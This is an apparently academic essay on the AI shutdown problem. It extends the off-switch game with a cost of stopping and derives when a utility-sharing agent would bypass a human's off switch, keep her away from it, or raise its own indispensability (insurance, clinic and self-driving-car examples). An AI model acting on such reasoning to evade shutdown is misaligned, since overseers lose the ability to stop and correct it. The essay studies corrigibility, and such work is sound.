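# The Zero Payoff for Shutdown in Off-Switch and Utility-Indifference Models

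## The off-switch game and the shutdown problem

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that stops when a person tells it to, and that tries neither to prevent that instruction nor to bring it about. In this literature, an agent is any AI system that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, from a chess program to an assistant that pays its owner's bills. Researchers study the problem largely with small mathematical models, which have to assign a number, called the shutdown payoff, to the outcome in which the agent is off. Most often the payoff is zero, or else the model assumes that somebody has already worked out a harmless way of shutting down.

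The usual starting points are the three-step model of a shutdown button in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) and the off-switch game in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The off-switch game is simpler, so it comes first.

### Expected utility and the reason to stay on

Both models describe an agent that maximises expected utility. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather. Without it, getting wet is worth 0 and staying dry is worth 10.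 Taking the umbrella therefore has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. An agent of this kind need not be selfish, because its utility function can depend on somebody else's welfare, as it does in the off-switch game.

An agent of this kind has a default reason to avoid the off switch. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) gave the example of a chess-playing robot, which he expected to resist being turned off unless its designers took special precautions. The argument doesn't depend on a survival instinct. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) explains why in terms of expected utility. The robot's utility function rewards won games, and a robot without power wins none, so a future in which it is unplugged scores very low. Any action that makes unplugging less likely therefore raises the robot's expected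 utility, unless the action sacrifices too many wins. Stuart Russell, who helped devise the off-switch game, has a shorter version about a robot on an errand: you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, grants that the argument fails for some goals, such as turning oneself off, though he thinks such goals are irrelevant to most real systems.

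The reach of the argument is disputed. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) points out that an agent may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, and that staying on can serve one goal while damaging another. So we can't conclude that the agent will resist shutdown without specifying what else it values and how much. That seems right, and it also describes the two models fairly well. In the off-switch game, the agent values only what the human values. In the three-step model, the designers keep the agent's original goal and try to attach the right value to shutdown.

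### The off-switch game

The game has two players, a human and an agent. The agent is considering an action, a, and aims to do what is best by the human's utility function. It does not know that function exactly, because people cannot write down everything they want. The agent therefore has only a probability distribution over U_a, the action's utility for the human, whereas the human knows U_a.

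The agent moves first and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling the switch. It can defer, written w(a), which means that it announces the action and waits while the human either allows it or switches the agent off. Or it can switch itself off. The payoffs, which the two players share, are these:

| Agent's move | Human would switch it off | Human would let it proceed |
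|---|---|---|
| Defer, w(a) | 0 | U_a |
| Act, a | U_a | U_a |
| Switch itself off, s | 0 | 0 |

Every outcome in which the agent is off without having acted has a payoff of 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assign that value "without loss of generality", on the grounds that a utility scale has no natural zero point.

Suppose the agent handles a woman's household paperwork and has found her a cheaper car insurance policy. The action is to move her to the new policy. This is worth 6 to her if she cares only about the price, and −9 if she relies on a clause in the old policy that lets her son drive the car. She knows which is true, but the agent does not, and it assigns the first possibility a probability of two thirds.

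If the agent acts at once, its expected utility is then 2/3 × 6 − 1/3 × 9 = 1. If it switches itself off, its utility is 0. If it defers and the woman decides sensibly, she allows the move when it is worth 6 and stops it when it is worth −9. Deferring is therefore the best option, with an expected utility of 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 0 = 4.

The general measure of this advantage is the incentive to defer:

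Δ = E[π(U_a)U_a] − max{E[U_a], 0}

E stands for the expected value, and π(U_a) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead when its value is U_a. The first term is the agent's expected payoff from deferring, since it gets U_a if the human allows the action and 0 if she does not. The second term is the expected payoff of the better alternative, acting at once or switching itself off. In the insurance case, Δ is 4 − 1 = 3, which is the expected loss (a one-third chance of losing 9) that the woman's veto removes. When Δ is negative, the agent prefers not to defer. It then acts if the action looks good on average and switches itself off if it does not, as Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) restate it in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*.

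Theorem 1, the main result, is that Δ is never negative if the human is rational, whatever the agent believes about U_a. A rational human allows the action when U_a is zero or more and switches the agent off when U_a is below zero. She therefore stops the agent only when the action would be bad for her, and the agent, which wants only what is good for her, loses nothing by stopping. The agent learns from her decision whether U_a is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to a standard theorem about the value of information, by which free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision-maker who can act on it.

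The second part of the theorem is that Δ is strictly positive, and deferring is the only best move, whenever the agent gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. This holds even if the agent is very confident. If the agent in the insurance case is 99 per cent sure that the woman cares only about the price, acting at once has an expected utility of 5.85 and deferring has 5.94. The incentive to defer shrinks to 0.09 but remains positive. It falls to zero only at complete certainty, when the agent is indifferent to deferring.

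All of this depends on the link between the human's decision and the value of the action. If the woman were replaced by a random event, such as lightning that cuts the power with a fixed probability, there would be no link. Deferring would then be worth something between the value of acting and zero, so it could never beat the better of the two. Human error only weakens the link. Wängberg and colleagues model error as a probability that the human makes the wrong choice. If the woman in the example decides correctly with probability p, whether the action would be good or bad for her, deferring is worth 4p − 3(1 − p), or 7p − 3. That exceeds the 1 the agent expects from acting at once only if she is right more than four times in seven. Below that, an agent that cares only about her interests bypasses her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this and think it is sometimes appropriate. For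 example, they think a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not show the child a big red off switch.

### The three-step shutdown model

Soares and colleagues had addressed the problem a year earlier. They wanted to design a corrigible agent, one that cooperates when its programmers step in to correct it, even though most goals would give it reasons to resist. They doubted that making the agent uncertain about its objective would be enough. In their example, the programmers tell an agent to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, and trust that they can voice their own dissatisfaction if it behaves alarmingly. The agent would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop the drugging. The off-switch game avoids this problem because its agent treats the human's decision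 as evidence about the quantity it is maximising, but that doesn't help a designer who has specified the wrong quantity.

Their own model therefore allows the goal to be wrong. The agent takes a first action, the programmers either press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which before taking a second action. The agent plans backwards, choosing the first action with the highest expected utility on the assumption that its second will be whatever scores best given what has happened. The difficulty is that the first action can change the probability of a press. The agent might disable the button or talk the programmers out of using it.

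Two utility functions go into the model. The normal utility function, U_N, is what the agent is to maximise as long as nobody has pressed the button. It is the programmers' first attempt at stating their goals, possibly a flawed one, and hence the need for a button. The shutdown utility function, U_S, is what the agent is to maximise after a press, and it rewards shutting down. The task is to combine the two into a single function U that meets five desiderata:

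1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself, or to cause a press in some other way.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise the agent maximises U_N.

The obvious way to combine U_N and U_S is to score the agent by U_N if the button is not pressed and by U_S if it is. In the simplest version, U_S gives a fixed reward for any final action that counts as a shutdown and a lower score for everything else. Suppose the agent expects 10 from carrying on with its task, the chance of a press is one half, and jamming the button would lower its utility by 1. With a shutdown reward of 4, leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 7 and jamming it has 9, so the agent jams it. With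 a reward of 20, the agent would rather be off, and Soares and colleagues warn that it might do deliberate harm to make the programmers press the button. With a reward of 10, it has no reason to do either. But the agent's prospects change as it works, so a reward that matches them at first may not match them later. Utility indifference, which Soares and colleagues examine next, adds a compensation term that keeps the agent's expected utility the same whether or not the button is pressed. They knew of no function that meets all five desiderata.

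They also take U_S as given, though they admit in a footnote that this is unrealistic because defining safe shutdown behaviour is itself a difficult problem. For example, an agent that has started constructing a building may endanger people nearby if it drops control of its heavy machinery as soon as it receives the shutdown signal.

Ordinary machines have the same problem. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) notes that even pressing an escalator's stop button without cause can injure riders. He treats process plants as a separate case because they have to be shut down in sequence. The European Union's AI Act requires that a stop button or similar procedure bring a high-risk system "to a halt in a safe state", but Perez finds that legal instruments rarely specify what a safe state is. Thorstad defines the shutdown problem relative to particular circumstances because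 the desirable shutdown behaviour may depend on them.

### Stopping halfway

The insurance example already contains a case of this kind, because moving a driver from one policy to another takes more than one step. Suppose the agent has cancelled the old policy and is about to buy the new one when the woman switches the agent off for an unrelated reason. The next morning she drives to work without cover, and she may not know it. She is worse off than if the agent had never touched her insurance.

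The payoff table omits the case from that morning, in which the agent is switched off between the cancellation and the purchase. Its zeros describe an agent that is switched off before it has done anything, which leaves her affairs as they were. In the simplest three-step model, the problem is that U_S gives the same fixed reward for halting before the cancellation, after the purchase, or in between. Suppose the agent correctly foresees the uninsured drive and counts it against shutting down at that moment. Does an agent that wants only what is good for her then have a reason to keep her away from the switch?

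## What the zero payoff for switching off assumes

The zeros in the payoff table are partly a choice of scale, like where to put zero on a thermometer, and this choice does no harm even when being off is a disaster. But they also reflect assumptions about the world that can be true before a task begins and false once it is under way.

### When zero is only a choice of scale

Call the human's utility V_act if the action goes ahead and V_off if the agent is off. Neither number means anything by itself, because adding the same constant to every utility leaves all of the agent's choices as they were. What matters is the difference between them:

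D = V_act − V_off

D is how much better things are for the human if the action goes ahead than if the agent is off. The three moves in the off-switch game then have these expected utilities, with π again standing for the probability that the human allows the action:

- Acting at once: E[V_off] + E[D]
- Switching itself off: E[V_off]
- Deferring: E[V_off] + E[π(D)D]

Deferring has this value because the outcome is V_off if the human stops the agent and V_off + D if she allows the action. Since E[V_off] occurs in all three lines, it drops out of every comparison between them, and the incentive to defer becomes:

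Δ = E[π(D)D] − max{E[D], 0}

This is Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' formula with D in place of U_a. Their Theorem 1 also holds if a rational human is now defined as one who allows the action when D is zero or more.

A change of scale would let us subtract only a single constant, but V_off may vary from case to case, and the agent may not know it. We can still subtract it because the agent's move doesn't affect which case it is in, so the expected payoff of each of the three moves changes by the same amount.

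In the insurance example, suppose a new tax makes every policy worth 20 less to the woman. Leaving her on the old policy is now worth −20, and moving her is worth −14, or −29 if she needs the clause that covers her son. With the agent's probabilities unchanged, acting at once is worth −19, switching itself off −20 and deferring −16. The incentive to defer is 3, as it was before the tax. If the agent thinks the tax has only an even chance of applying to her, the three values are −9, −10 and −6, and the incentive is still 3.

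However, the woman has to make the same subtraction. After the tax, moving to the new policy has a negative value in both cases. If she stopped every action that left her worse off than she was last year, she would stop this one whether or not she needed the clause. Deferring would then be worth −20, compared with −19 for acting at once, so the agent would bypass her. Her original rule, which depends only on the sign of U_a, works because U_a is measured relative to the off outcome.

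The same goes for the analysis by Wängberg and colleagues, who write the zero into their description of the game. They group cases by whether U_a is negative or non-negative, then work out the agent's best move from five quantities: the probability that U_a is non-negative, its expected value in each group, and the probability in each group that the human decides rationally. They justify the zero on the grounds that positive linear transformations of the payoffs never affect strategic play. That is true as long as the transformation includes the off payoff, but adding a constant to U_a alone could move a case from one group to the other. With D in place of U_a, their calculation works for any off payoff.

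Two later papers drop the assumption that switching off has a payoff of zero. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study a version in which the human and the agent each see only part of the situation. They write the off payoff as u_o(S), which can vary with the state of the world, S. If the human infers nothing from the agent's choice to defer, she decides by the expected difference, D, between the action's payoff and the off payoff. Their worked examples still use an off payoff of zero.

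Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, treat being off as a return to the status quo. The agent has to estimate what the status quo is worth to the human, as it does for its own proposal. In their example, the human works for an online retailer and is handling a customer's refund request. The status quo is whatever she would have done unaided, such as refunding the customer immediately. They find that if the human is rational, an agent uncertain of her utility does best to defer to her, as we would expect from the argument with D.

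### What else the table assumes

A choice of scale can set one outcome to zero. The payoff table gives the same value to every outcome in which the agent is off, and it makes some other assumptions that have nothing to do with scale:

- It makes no difference whether the human switches the agent off or the agent switches itself off.
- Waiting is free. The action is worth U_a whether the agent acts at once or asks first and gets permission.
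- Stopping comes before the action. There is no outcome in which the agent is off and the action is half done.
- Being off has the same value whatever the task and whenever it happens.
- The human responds to D, and not to the value of the action alone.

Researchers have focused most on the utility lost by waiting. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) examine three assumptions behind the off-switch result: that the human and the agent play only once, that the human is rational, and that her feedback is free. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework the game comes from.) They show that minor changes to these assumptions can produce an agent that is no longer corrigible. Garber and colleagues also assume free feedback in their model, and they credit Freedman and Gleave with showing that the main results depend on this assumption.

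If answering the agent's question lowers the woman's payoff by 1, through lost time and annoyance, the incentive to defer falls from 3 to 2. If it lowers her payoff by more than 3, the agent does better not to ask. Benavoli and colleagues also add a penalty for deferring, and find that an agent that is certain of the human's utility then never defers, even to a perfectly rational human, whereas without the penalty it would be indifferent.

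If halting between the cancellation and the purchase is worth −12 and never having started is worth 0, no choice of scale can make these two off outcomes equal. Adding 12 to every utility raises the value of halting to 0, but it also raises the value of never having started to 12. The gap between them, h, is how much worse the world is if the agent stops now than if it had never begun the task. The standard models assume that h is 0.

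Other assumptions fail at this point too. Waiting puts the woman at risk, because she has no cover while the agent waits for her reply. It also matters who switches the agent off, because the agent can time its own shutdown for a moment when she has a policy, whereas she may press the switch at any moment. She also may not respond to D. Before the task begins, switching off leaves her life as it is, so she knows what she is comparing the action with. Halfway through, she can make the comparison only if she knows that the old policy is gone.

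If she knows, and the only choice left is between finishing and halting, the argument with D applies again to that choice, so we can set halting to zero and measure finishing against it. But the agent also decided earlier whether to cancel the old policy, and in that decision the two off outcomes must have different values.

### When rewards add up over time

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse a single decision and leave sequences of decisions to future work. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward after each step and tries to maximise the total. In this setting, a modeller cannot freely choose the value of the off state, even if stopping does no harm.

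Suppose a task lasts ten steps and gives the agent a reward of 1 for each step, while the off state gives 0. The agent gets 10 by running to the end and 3 by stopping after three steps, so it avoids being off. If we subtract 2 from the reward for each step and leave the off state at 0, the agent loses 1 for every step it is on, and its best plan is to switch off immediately.

| Reward per step while on | Reward per step while off | Total if it stops at once | Total if it stops after 3 steps | Total if it runs all 10 |
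|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −10 |
| −1 | −2 | −20 | −17 | −10 |

Subtracting 2 from each step wouldn't change the agent's choice if every plan had the same number of steps, since all the totals would fall by the same amount. But an agent that can stop early avoids the deduction for the remaining steps, so long plans lose more than short ones. In the last row, the off state also loses 2 per step, so every total is 20 lower than in the first row and the agent again chooses to stay on.

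If the reward per step is r while the agent is on and r_off while it is off, then being on for k of the ten steps earns 10r_off + k(r − r_off). Only the difference between r and r_off affects the agent's choice of k, just as only D matters in the off-switch game. Giving the off state a reward of 0 therefore assumes that being off for a step is exactly as good as being on for a step with a reward of 0. Any safety condition that compares shutdown with zero relies on a similar assumption. One example is caution, which requires that shutting the agent down have non-negative expected utility for the human.

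In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) found this effect in AIXI, a theoretical agent whose designers had never chosen a value for being off. AIXI is an idealised reinforcement learner that can learn any computable environment, though no real computer could run it. It predicts its next observation by weighing all the programs that might be producing its observations. Some of these programs stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance, so the probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1.

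Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, after which it sees and does nothing. If the probabilities add up to 0.9, the agent has a 0.1 chance of dying at that step. The missing 0.1 adds nothing to the agent's expected reward. Martin and colleagues prove that every plan therefore has the same value as it would if the agent had a 0.1 chance of entering a permanent state where the reward is always 0. So the agent behaves as if death had a reward of zero, although its design doesn't specify that number.

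Two more theorems describe the consequences for a version of the agent that already knows its environment. If all rewards are zero or more, and at least one available action has a value above zero, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1, as they usually do, and the best when they lie between −1 and 0. Adding a constant to all rewards changes the agent's behavior, which it normally wouldn't for a reinforcement learner, because the reward for death stays at 0 while the others move. Designers can prevent this by adding an explicit death state and choosing its reward.

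The version of AIXI that has to learn about its environment never observes its own death, so it becomes ever more confident that it will survive on its current path, however dangerous the environment is. For the same reason, an agent can't learn from its own history what being off is worth. Its designers have to tell it, or it has to learn this from other people.

Hutter has since questioned part of this in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025). He and Wyeth know of no strong arguments that the shortfall tends to coincide with a chance of death, and they think it equally natural to read it as total ignorance about what comes next. Their objection is to how the 2016 paper finds a probability of death inside AIXI, so the problem of valuing death remains for any agent that does expect its history to end. Wyeth and Hutter also extend AIXI to goals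 other than adding up rewards, and they point out that if the shortfall is read as a chance of death, someone has to assign a utility to histories that break off.

One of their examples shows how much depends on that utility. At each step an agent chooses 1 or 2 and receives that number as its reward, but each time it chooses 2 there is an even chance that everything ends before the reward arrives. Later rewards count for less, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing 1 is worth 1. Always choosing 2 is worth 2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + …), or 2/3, so the agent should always choose 1. This calculation assigns a value of zero to each step after the end. If each of those steps were worth d instead, always choosing 2 would gain 2d/3 and would be better than always choosing 1 for any d above 1/2.

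Martin and colleagues suggest that their result could be used as a safety measure, since an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself until it was dangerous. Wängberg and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2016 paper, list this as "suicidality" among four approaches to corrigibility, reasoning that an agent that prefers to be off can probably do only limited damage. But the agent might do damage while switching itself off, or leave something dangerous half finished, and a payoff of 0 for being off doesn't reflect either risk. Martin and colleagues concede that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge.

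### Shutdown as an emergency stop

When they move from the off-switch game to the shutdown problem, Benavoli and colleagues make the value of being off independent of the task. They describe each of the agent's options as a pair, [a, x], where a is 1 if the agent shuts down and 0 if it does not, and x is what it does about its task. They then require that the human's preferences about shutdown do not depend on her preferences about the task, or the other way round. Their reason is that a shutdown command works as an "emergency stop", whose utility has nothing to do with what the agent is helping her with. Given that requirement and some standard conditions on preferences, utility is a sum of two parts:

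ν([a, x]) = ν₁(a) + ν₂(x)

Shutting down adds or subtracts the same amount whatever the agent is doing. This amount is later allowed to depend on whether the human has asked for a shutdown, but still not on the task.

The insurance case violates the requirement. Suppose the woman relies on the clause that covers her son. Before the agent cancels the old policy, she prefers the agent to be off, because that is worth 0 to her and the move is worth −9. Once the old policy is gone, she prefers the agent to continue, because a policy that excludes her son is still worth −9 and having no policy is worth −12. No sum of the two parts can represent both preferences, since ν₁(1) would have to be larger than ν₁(0) before the cancellation and smaller after it. In terms of D, the difference between going ahead and being off changes from −9 to 3.

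The requirement has some merit as a rule for the agent, because a stop button that works only when the agent thinks it should stop is not much use in an emergency. But the agent in this model maximises the human's preferences, so the rule is also a claim about what she prefers, and that claim is false halfway through the task.

Benavoli and colleagues do consider what happens after a shutdown. In their example, an aircraft's autopilot is safe to switch off because a qualified pilot can take over. Where there is no such person, they expect the system to enter a fail-safe state. They conclude that "we only need to ensure" that the surrounding infrastructure can handle the transition. This is a reasonable way to justify a harmless off state, but the zero payoff then depends on arrangements outside the model, which someone has to provide for each task. For the woman with the car, it would be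 enough if her old insurer kept her covered for a week after a cancellation.

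## How a cost of stopping changes the off-switch game

If the insurer offers no such week of cover, the cost of stopping the agent between the cancellation and the purchase, h, is 12. Whether the agent then has a reason to keep the woman away from the switch depends on what she considers when deciding whether to press it.

To see how a cost of stopping changes the game, we can add h to the payoff table of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The derivation below is an original extension of their game, not a published result. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) has the closest published model, which includes a fixed cost whenever the human steps in. But Tong gives shutdown itself a payoff of 0, and argues that the model has no "cost of shutdown" because each shutdown lasts only one round.

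### The new payoff table

Suppose the agent is partway through its task. U_a is now the value to the human of finishing the task, and −h is the value of halting, both measured relative to a world in which the agent never began.

| Agent's move | Human would switch it off | Human would let it proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Defer, w(a) | −h | U_a |
| Act, a | U_a | U_a |
| Switch itself off, s | −h | −h |

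Acting now means finishing the task without giving the human a chance to stop it. With π as the probability that she lets the agent continue, the incentive to defer is:

Δ = E[πU_a − (1 − π)h] − max{E[U_a], −h}

In all the cases below, acting is at least as good as switching itself off, so we only need to compare deferring with acting. These two moves differ only when the human presses the switch, in which case deferring yields −h instead of U_a:

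Value of deferring − value of acting = E[(1 − π)(−U_a − h)]

A press therefore helps if U_a is below −h, and does harm if U_a is above it.

For example, suppose an agent is moving a small clinic's appointments to new booking software. The move is worth 10 to the clinic's manager if the software suits the clinic, and −20 if it lacks something the receptionists need. The agent assigns these outcomes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so finishing regardless has an expected value of 9 − 2 = 7. If the manager stops the agent halfway, the appointments will be split between the old system and the new one. h is 5 on a Sunday, when the staff can sort this out before anyone arrives, and 30 on a Monday morning, when patients are waiting at the desk.

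### A human who counts the cost

If the human knows h and stops the agent only when U_a is below −h, each press replaces U_a with the higher payoff −h, so deferring is never worse than acting. This is Theorem 1 with D = U_a + h, the difference in payoff between finishing and halting.

On Sunday, the manager stops the agent if the software is unsuitable, because stopping loses 5 and continuing loses 20. Deferring is worth 9 − 0.5 = 8.5, which is 1.5 more than acting. On Monday, she never stops it, because even unsuitable software is better than a half-finished move. Deferring and acting are both worth 7, so the agent is indifferent.

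*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) calls a human vigilant if she requests shutdown whenever shutdown is better in expectation. A vigilant human need not request it if shutting the agent down would do significant harm, so an agent can avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. However, an agent that shares the human's utility gains nothing from raising h as long as she decides correctly. It would rather lower h, because the value of deferring to her, E[max(U_a, −h)], can only fall as h rises. In the clinic, this value falls from 9 when h is 0 to 7 when h is 20 or more.

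### A human who overlooks the cost

Now suppose the human ignores h and stops the agent whenever U_a is below 0. She asks whether the task is a good idea, as she would have done before it began, and doesn't ask what state it is in. The difference between deferring and acting is then:

P(U_a < 0) × (E[−U_a | U_a < 0] − h)

The agent defers only if h is less than the average loss from finishing when finishing is bad, E[−U_a | U_a < 0]. In the clinic, this average is 20, so the agent lets the manager stop it on Sunday but not on Monday.

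| | h = 0 | h = 5 | h = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Defer to a manager who counts h | 9 | 8.5 | 7 |
| Defer to a manager who overlooks h | 9 | 8.5 | 6 |
| Δ if she overlooks h | 2 | 1.5 | −1 |

The insurance case has the same result as the Monday case. If the woman doesn't know that her old policy is gone, she stops the agent whenever the new policy would exclude her son. Deferring is then worth 2/3 × 6 − 1/3 × 12 = 0, while finishing regardless is worth 1. So an agent that wants only what is good for her, and correctly foresees the uninsured drive, has a reason to keep her away from the switch.

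The agent bypasses the human because it expects her use of the off switch to do more harm than good, not because it values its own survival. It may still be quite unsure whether the new policy suits her. In the original game, uncertainty about U_a was enough to make the agent defer to a rational human. It isn't enough here, because the agent learns only the sign of U_a from her decision, while the right choice depends on the sign of U_a + h.

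How much harm does it take? If the agent's belief about U_a is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the threshold for h depends on how far the mean is above zero:

| Mean of the agent's belief | Agent stops deferring when h exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80σ |
| σ | 0.53σ |
| 2σ | 0.37σ |

The surer the agent is that its task is worthwhile, the less harmful stopping has to be for the agent to bypass the human. At a mean of 2σ, the agent sees only about a 2 per cent chance that the task is bad, and expects that a bad task would most likely be only slightly bad. Stopping can then easily be worse than continuing a bad task. But the agent also gains less by bypassing the human, because it thinks a press is unlikely. If the clinic's agent thought unsuitable software only 1 per cent likely, deferring on the Monday would lower its expected payoff by 0.1 instead of 1. A small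 penalty for disabling the switch, such as a fine or lost trust, would then be enough to make the agent defer.

### A human who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who usually decides correctly but sometimes makes a mistake, mostly when little is at stake. They call her noisily rational. She lets the action go ahead with probability:

π(U_a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U_a/β))

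The parameter β sets how error-prone she is. She becomes perfectly rational as β approaches 0, and her decision gets closer to a coin toss as β grows. If β is 1, she allows an action worth −1 about 27 per cent of the time, but an action worth −3 only about 5 per cent of the time.

Their Theorem 2 gives the incentive to defer to her when h is 0 and the agent's belief is normal:

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

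Here π′ is the slope of π, or how quickly her chance of allowing the action rises as the action improves. C is the event that she corrects the agent by overruling its best guess. If μ is positive, the agent's best guess is to act, so correcting it means pressing the switch.

The proof uses the fact that E[Xf(X)] = E[X]E[f(X)] + σ²E[f′(X)] when X is normally distributed with variance σ² and f is suitably smooth. Applied to E[πU_a], this gives μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. When μ is positive, Δ is E[πU_a] − μ, which therefore equals σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]). The first term is what the agent gains because the human is more likely to press the switch when the action is bad. The second term, μ(1 − E[π]), is what the agent would lose if the switch were pressed just as often but at random, regardless of the action's value.

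To include the cost of stopping, suppose she knows h and her mistakes depend on the true difference, D = U_a + h. D is also normally distributed, with the same standard deviation and a mean of μ + h. We can therefore replace μ with μ + h in the theorem:

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ + h|Pr(C)

With μ = 0.25 and σ = β = 1, the agent defers when h is 0, because Δ is 0.205 − 0.25 × 0.449, or about 0.09. It doesn't defer when h is 1, because Δ is 0.164 − 1.25 × 0.260, or about −0.16. The human presses less often when h is 1 because she takes h into account, but each mistaken press does more damage, and a press would help in fewer cases.

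For this kind of belief and this kind of error, there is an exact condition for deferring:

|μ + h| < σ²/(2β)

This follows from comparing a case in which finishing is better than halting by some amount x with a case in which it is worse by x. If μ + h is positive, the agent thinks the first case is exp(2(μ + h)x/σ²) times as likely as the second. But the human is exp(x/β) times as likely to press the switch in the second case, where she should, as in the first. Deferring gains more than it loses if the second ratio is larger than the first, which is true for every x when μ + h < σ²/(2β). In the example, this limit is 0.5, so the agent stops deferring once h reaches 0.25.

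If she makes mistakes and also overlooks h, the limit is lower still. Each press lowers the payoff by h, but she presses as often as she would if h were zero, so Δ is about 0.09 − 0.45h. Δ reaches zero when h is about 0.21 and is −0.36 when h = 1.

These results don't depend much on the normal distribution or the particular error curve. Wängberg and colleagues allow any belief and any pattern of error, and we can add h to their calculation. Suppose the clinic's manager overlooks h and makes the wrong choice 5 per cent of the time, whether or not the software is suitable. Her correct presses of the off switch then gain 0.1 × 0.95 × (20 − h), and her mistaken ones lose 0.9 × 0.05 × (10 + h). The agent defers only if h is below about 10.4, compared with 20 if she made no such mistakes. This small error rate has a large effect because the software is usually suitable, which gives her many more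 chances to stop a good move than a bad one.

Mistakes also change the argument about indispensability. In the example with μ = 0.25, Δ falls to about −0.2 when h is near 1.75, then rises back towards zero, reaching about −0.15 when h is 2.75. It rises because the human almost never presses by mistake once stopping is costly enough. So an agent that could not bypass her and already had a fairly high h could do better by raising h further. This assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which is doubtful for someone who presses a button in a panic.

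### The toddler in the self-driving car

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an extreme example of a human who makes mistakes, a toddler alone in a self-driving car. The car's task is very clear, so σ is small. The child would struggle to understand a fault in the car's driving, let alone respond to it properly, so β is large. A small σ and a large β both bring σ²/(2β) closer to zero, so the car should not defer to the child.

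The argument for keeping the switch away from the child does not depend on what happens when the car stops. Pressing the switch while the car is parked outside the house only makes the child late, but cutting the engine in the fast lane of a motorway has an enormous cost, h. That cost makes the case for keeping the switch away from the child much stronger.

They add that the argument clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, because it rests on the child's limited reasoning. This still holds if the adult knows what the switch does. With μ = 0.25, σ = 1 and β = 0.1, the car defers for any h up to 4.75. For larger h, the expected loss from deferring is tiny, because she would hardly ever press the switch by mistake. But if she thinks the switch makes the car pull over when it actually cuts the engine, the car has a reason to bypass her even though her reasoning is sound.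 So a high cost of stopping can lead the car to treat competent adults who are missing one fact the way it treats the toddler.

Designers could respond by making the agent less certain, since a larger σ raises the limit σ²/(2β). If μ + h is 1.25 and β is 1, the agent defers once σ exceeds about 1.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this kind of adjustment in the original game and found that the agent is most useful when its uncertainty matches its evidence. If designers inflate the uncertainty, the agent defers more readily but produces less value, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

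### When a press looks like a mistake

An agent that bypasses people because of h relies on its own estimate of h and its own explanation of why they press the off switch. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies the general form of this problem. In its model, a human gives orders and a robot either follows them or does what it thinks she would really prefer. The paper proves that if she isn't perfectly rational, a robot that infers her preferences optimally does better than one that always obeys. It also gives the example of a car, which should defer to an owner who takes over because it is driving too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

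The proof assumes that the robot has the right model of the human. Milli and colleagues show that such a robot never follows an order that would be wrong under every set of preferences it considers possible. On the Monday, the clinic's agent thinks the worst the software can do is −20, and halting costs 30, so a press would be wrong in every case it considers possible. If the manager presses anyway, the agent will conclude that she has forgotten about the half-moved appointments. But she may have just read that the new software exposes patients' records, a possibility the agent never considered.

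Milli and colleagues find that a robot is less obedient than it should be when its model leaves out something the human cares about, and that a robot whose model includes irrelevant features is more obedient. They recommend that designers make robots err on the side of obedience for now, for example by giving them more complex models of what people might want. For the clinic's agent, this would mean assigning some probability to losses much greater than 20.

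The agent could also have the wrong value for h. If it believes that h is 30 when it is actually 5, it bypasses the manager and gives up an expected gain of 1.5. The opposite mistake loses 1. These amounts are similar, so the averages alone don't justify a strong preference for obedience here. The better reason to prefer obedience is that the manager can't correct the first mistake, because the agent has bypassed her.

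### Warning the human

An agent that expects the human to overlook h can tell her what stopping now would do, instead of bypassing her or accepting a harmful shutdown. If she believes the agent, she takes h into account, and deferring to her is then never worse than acting.

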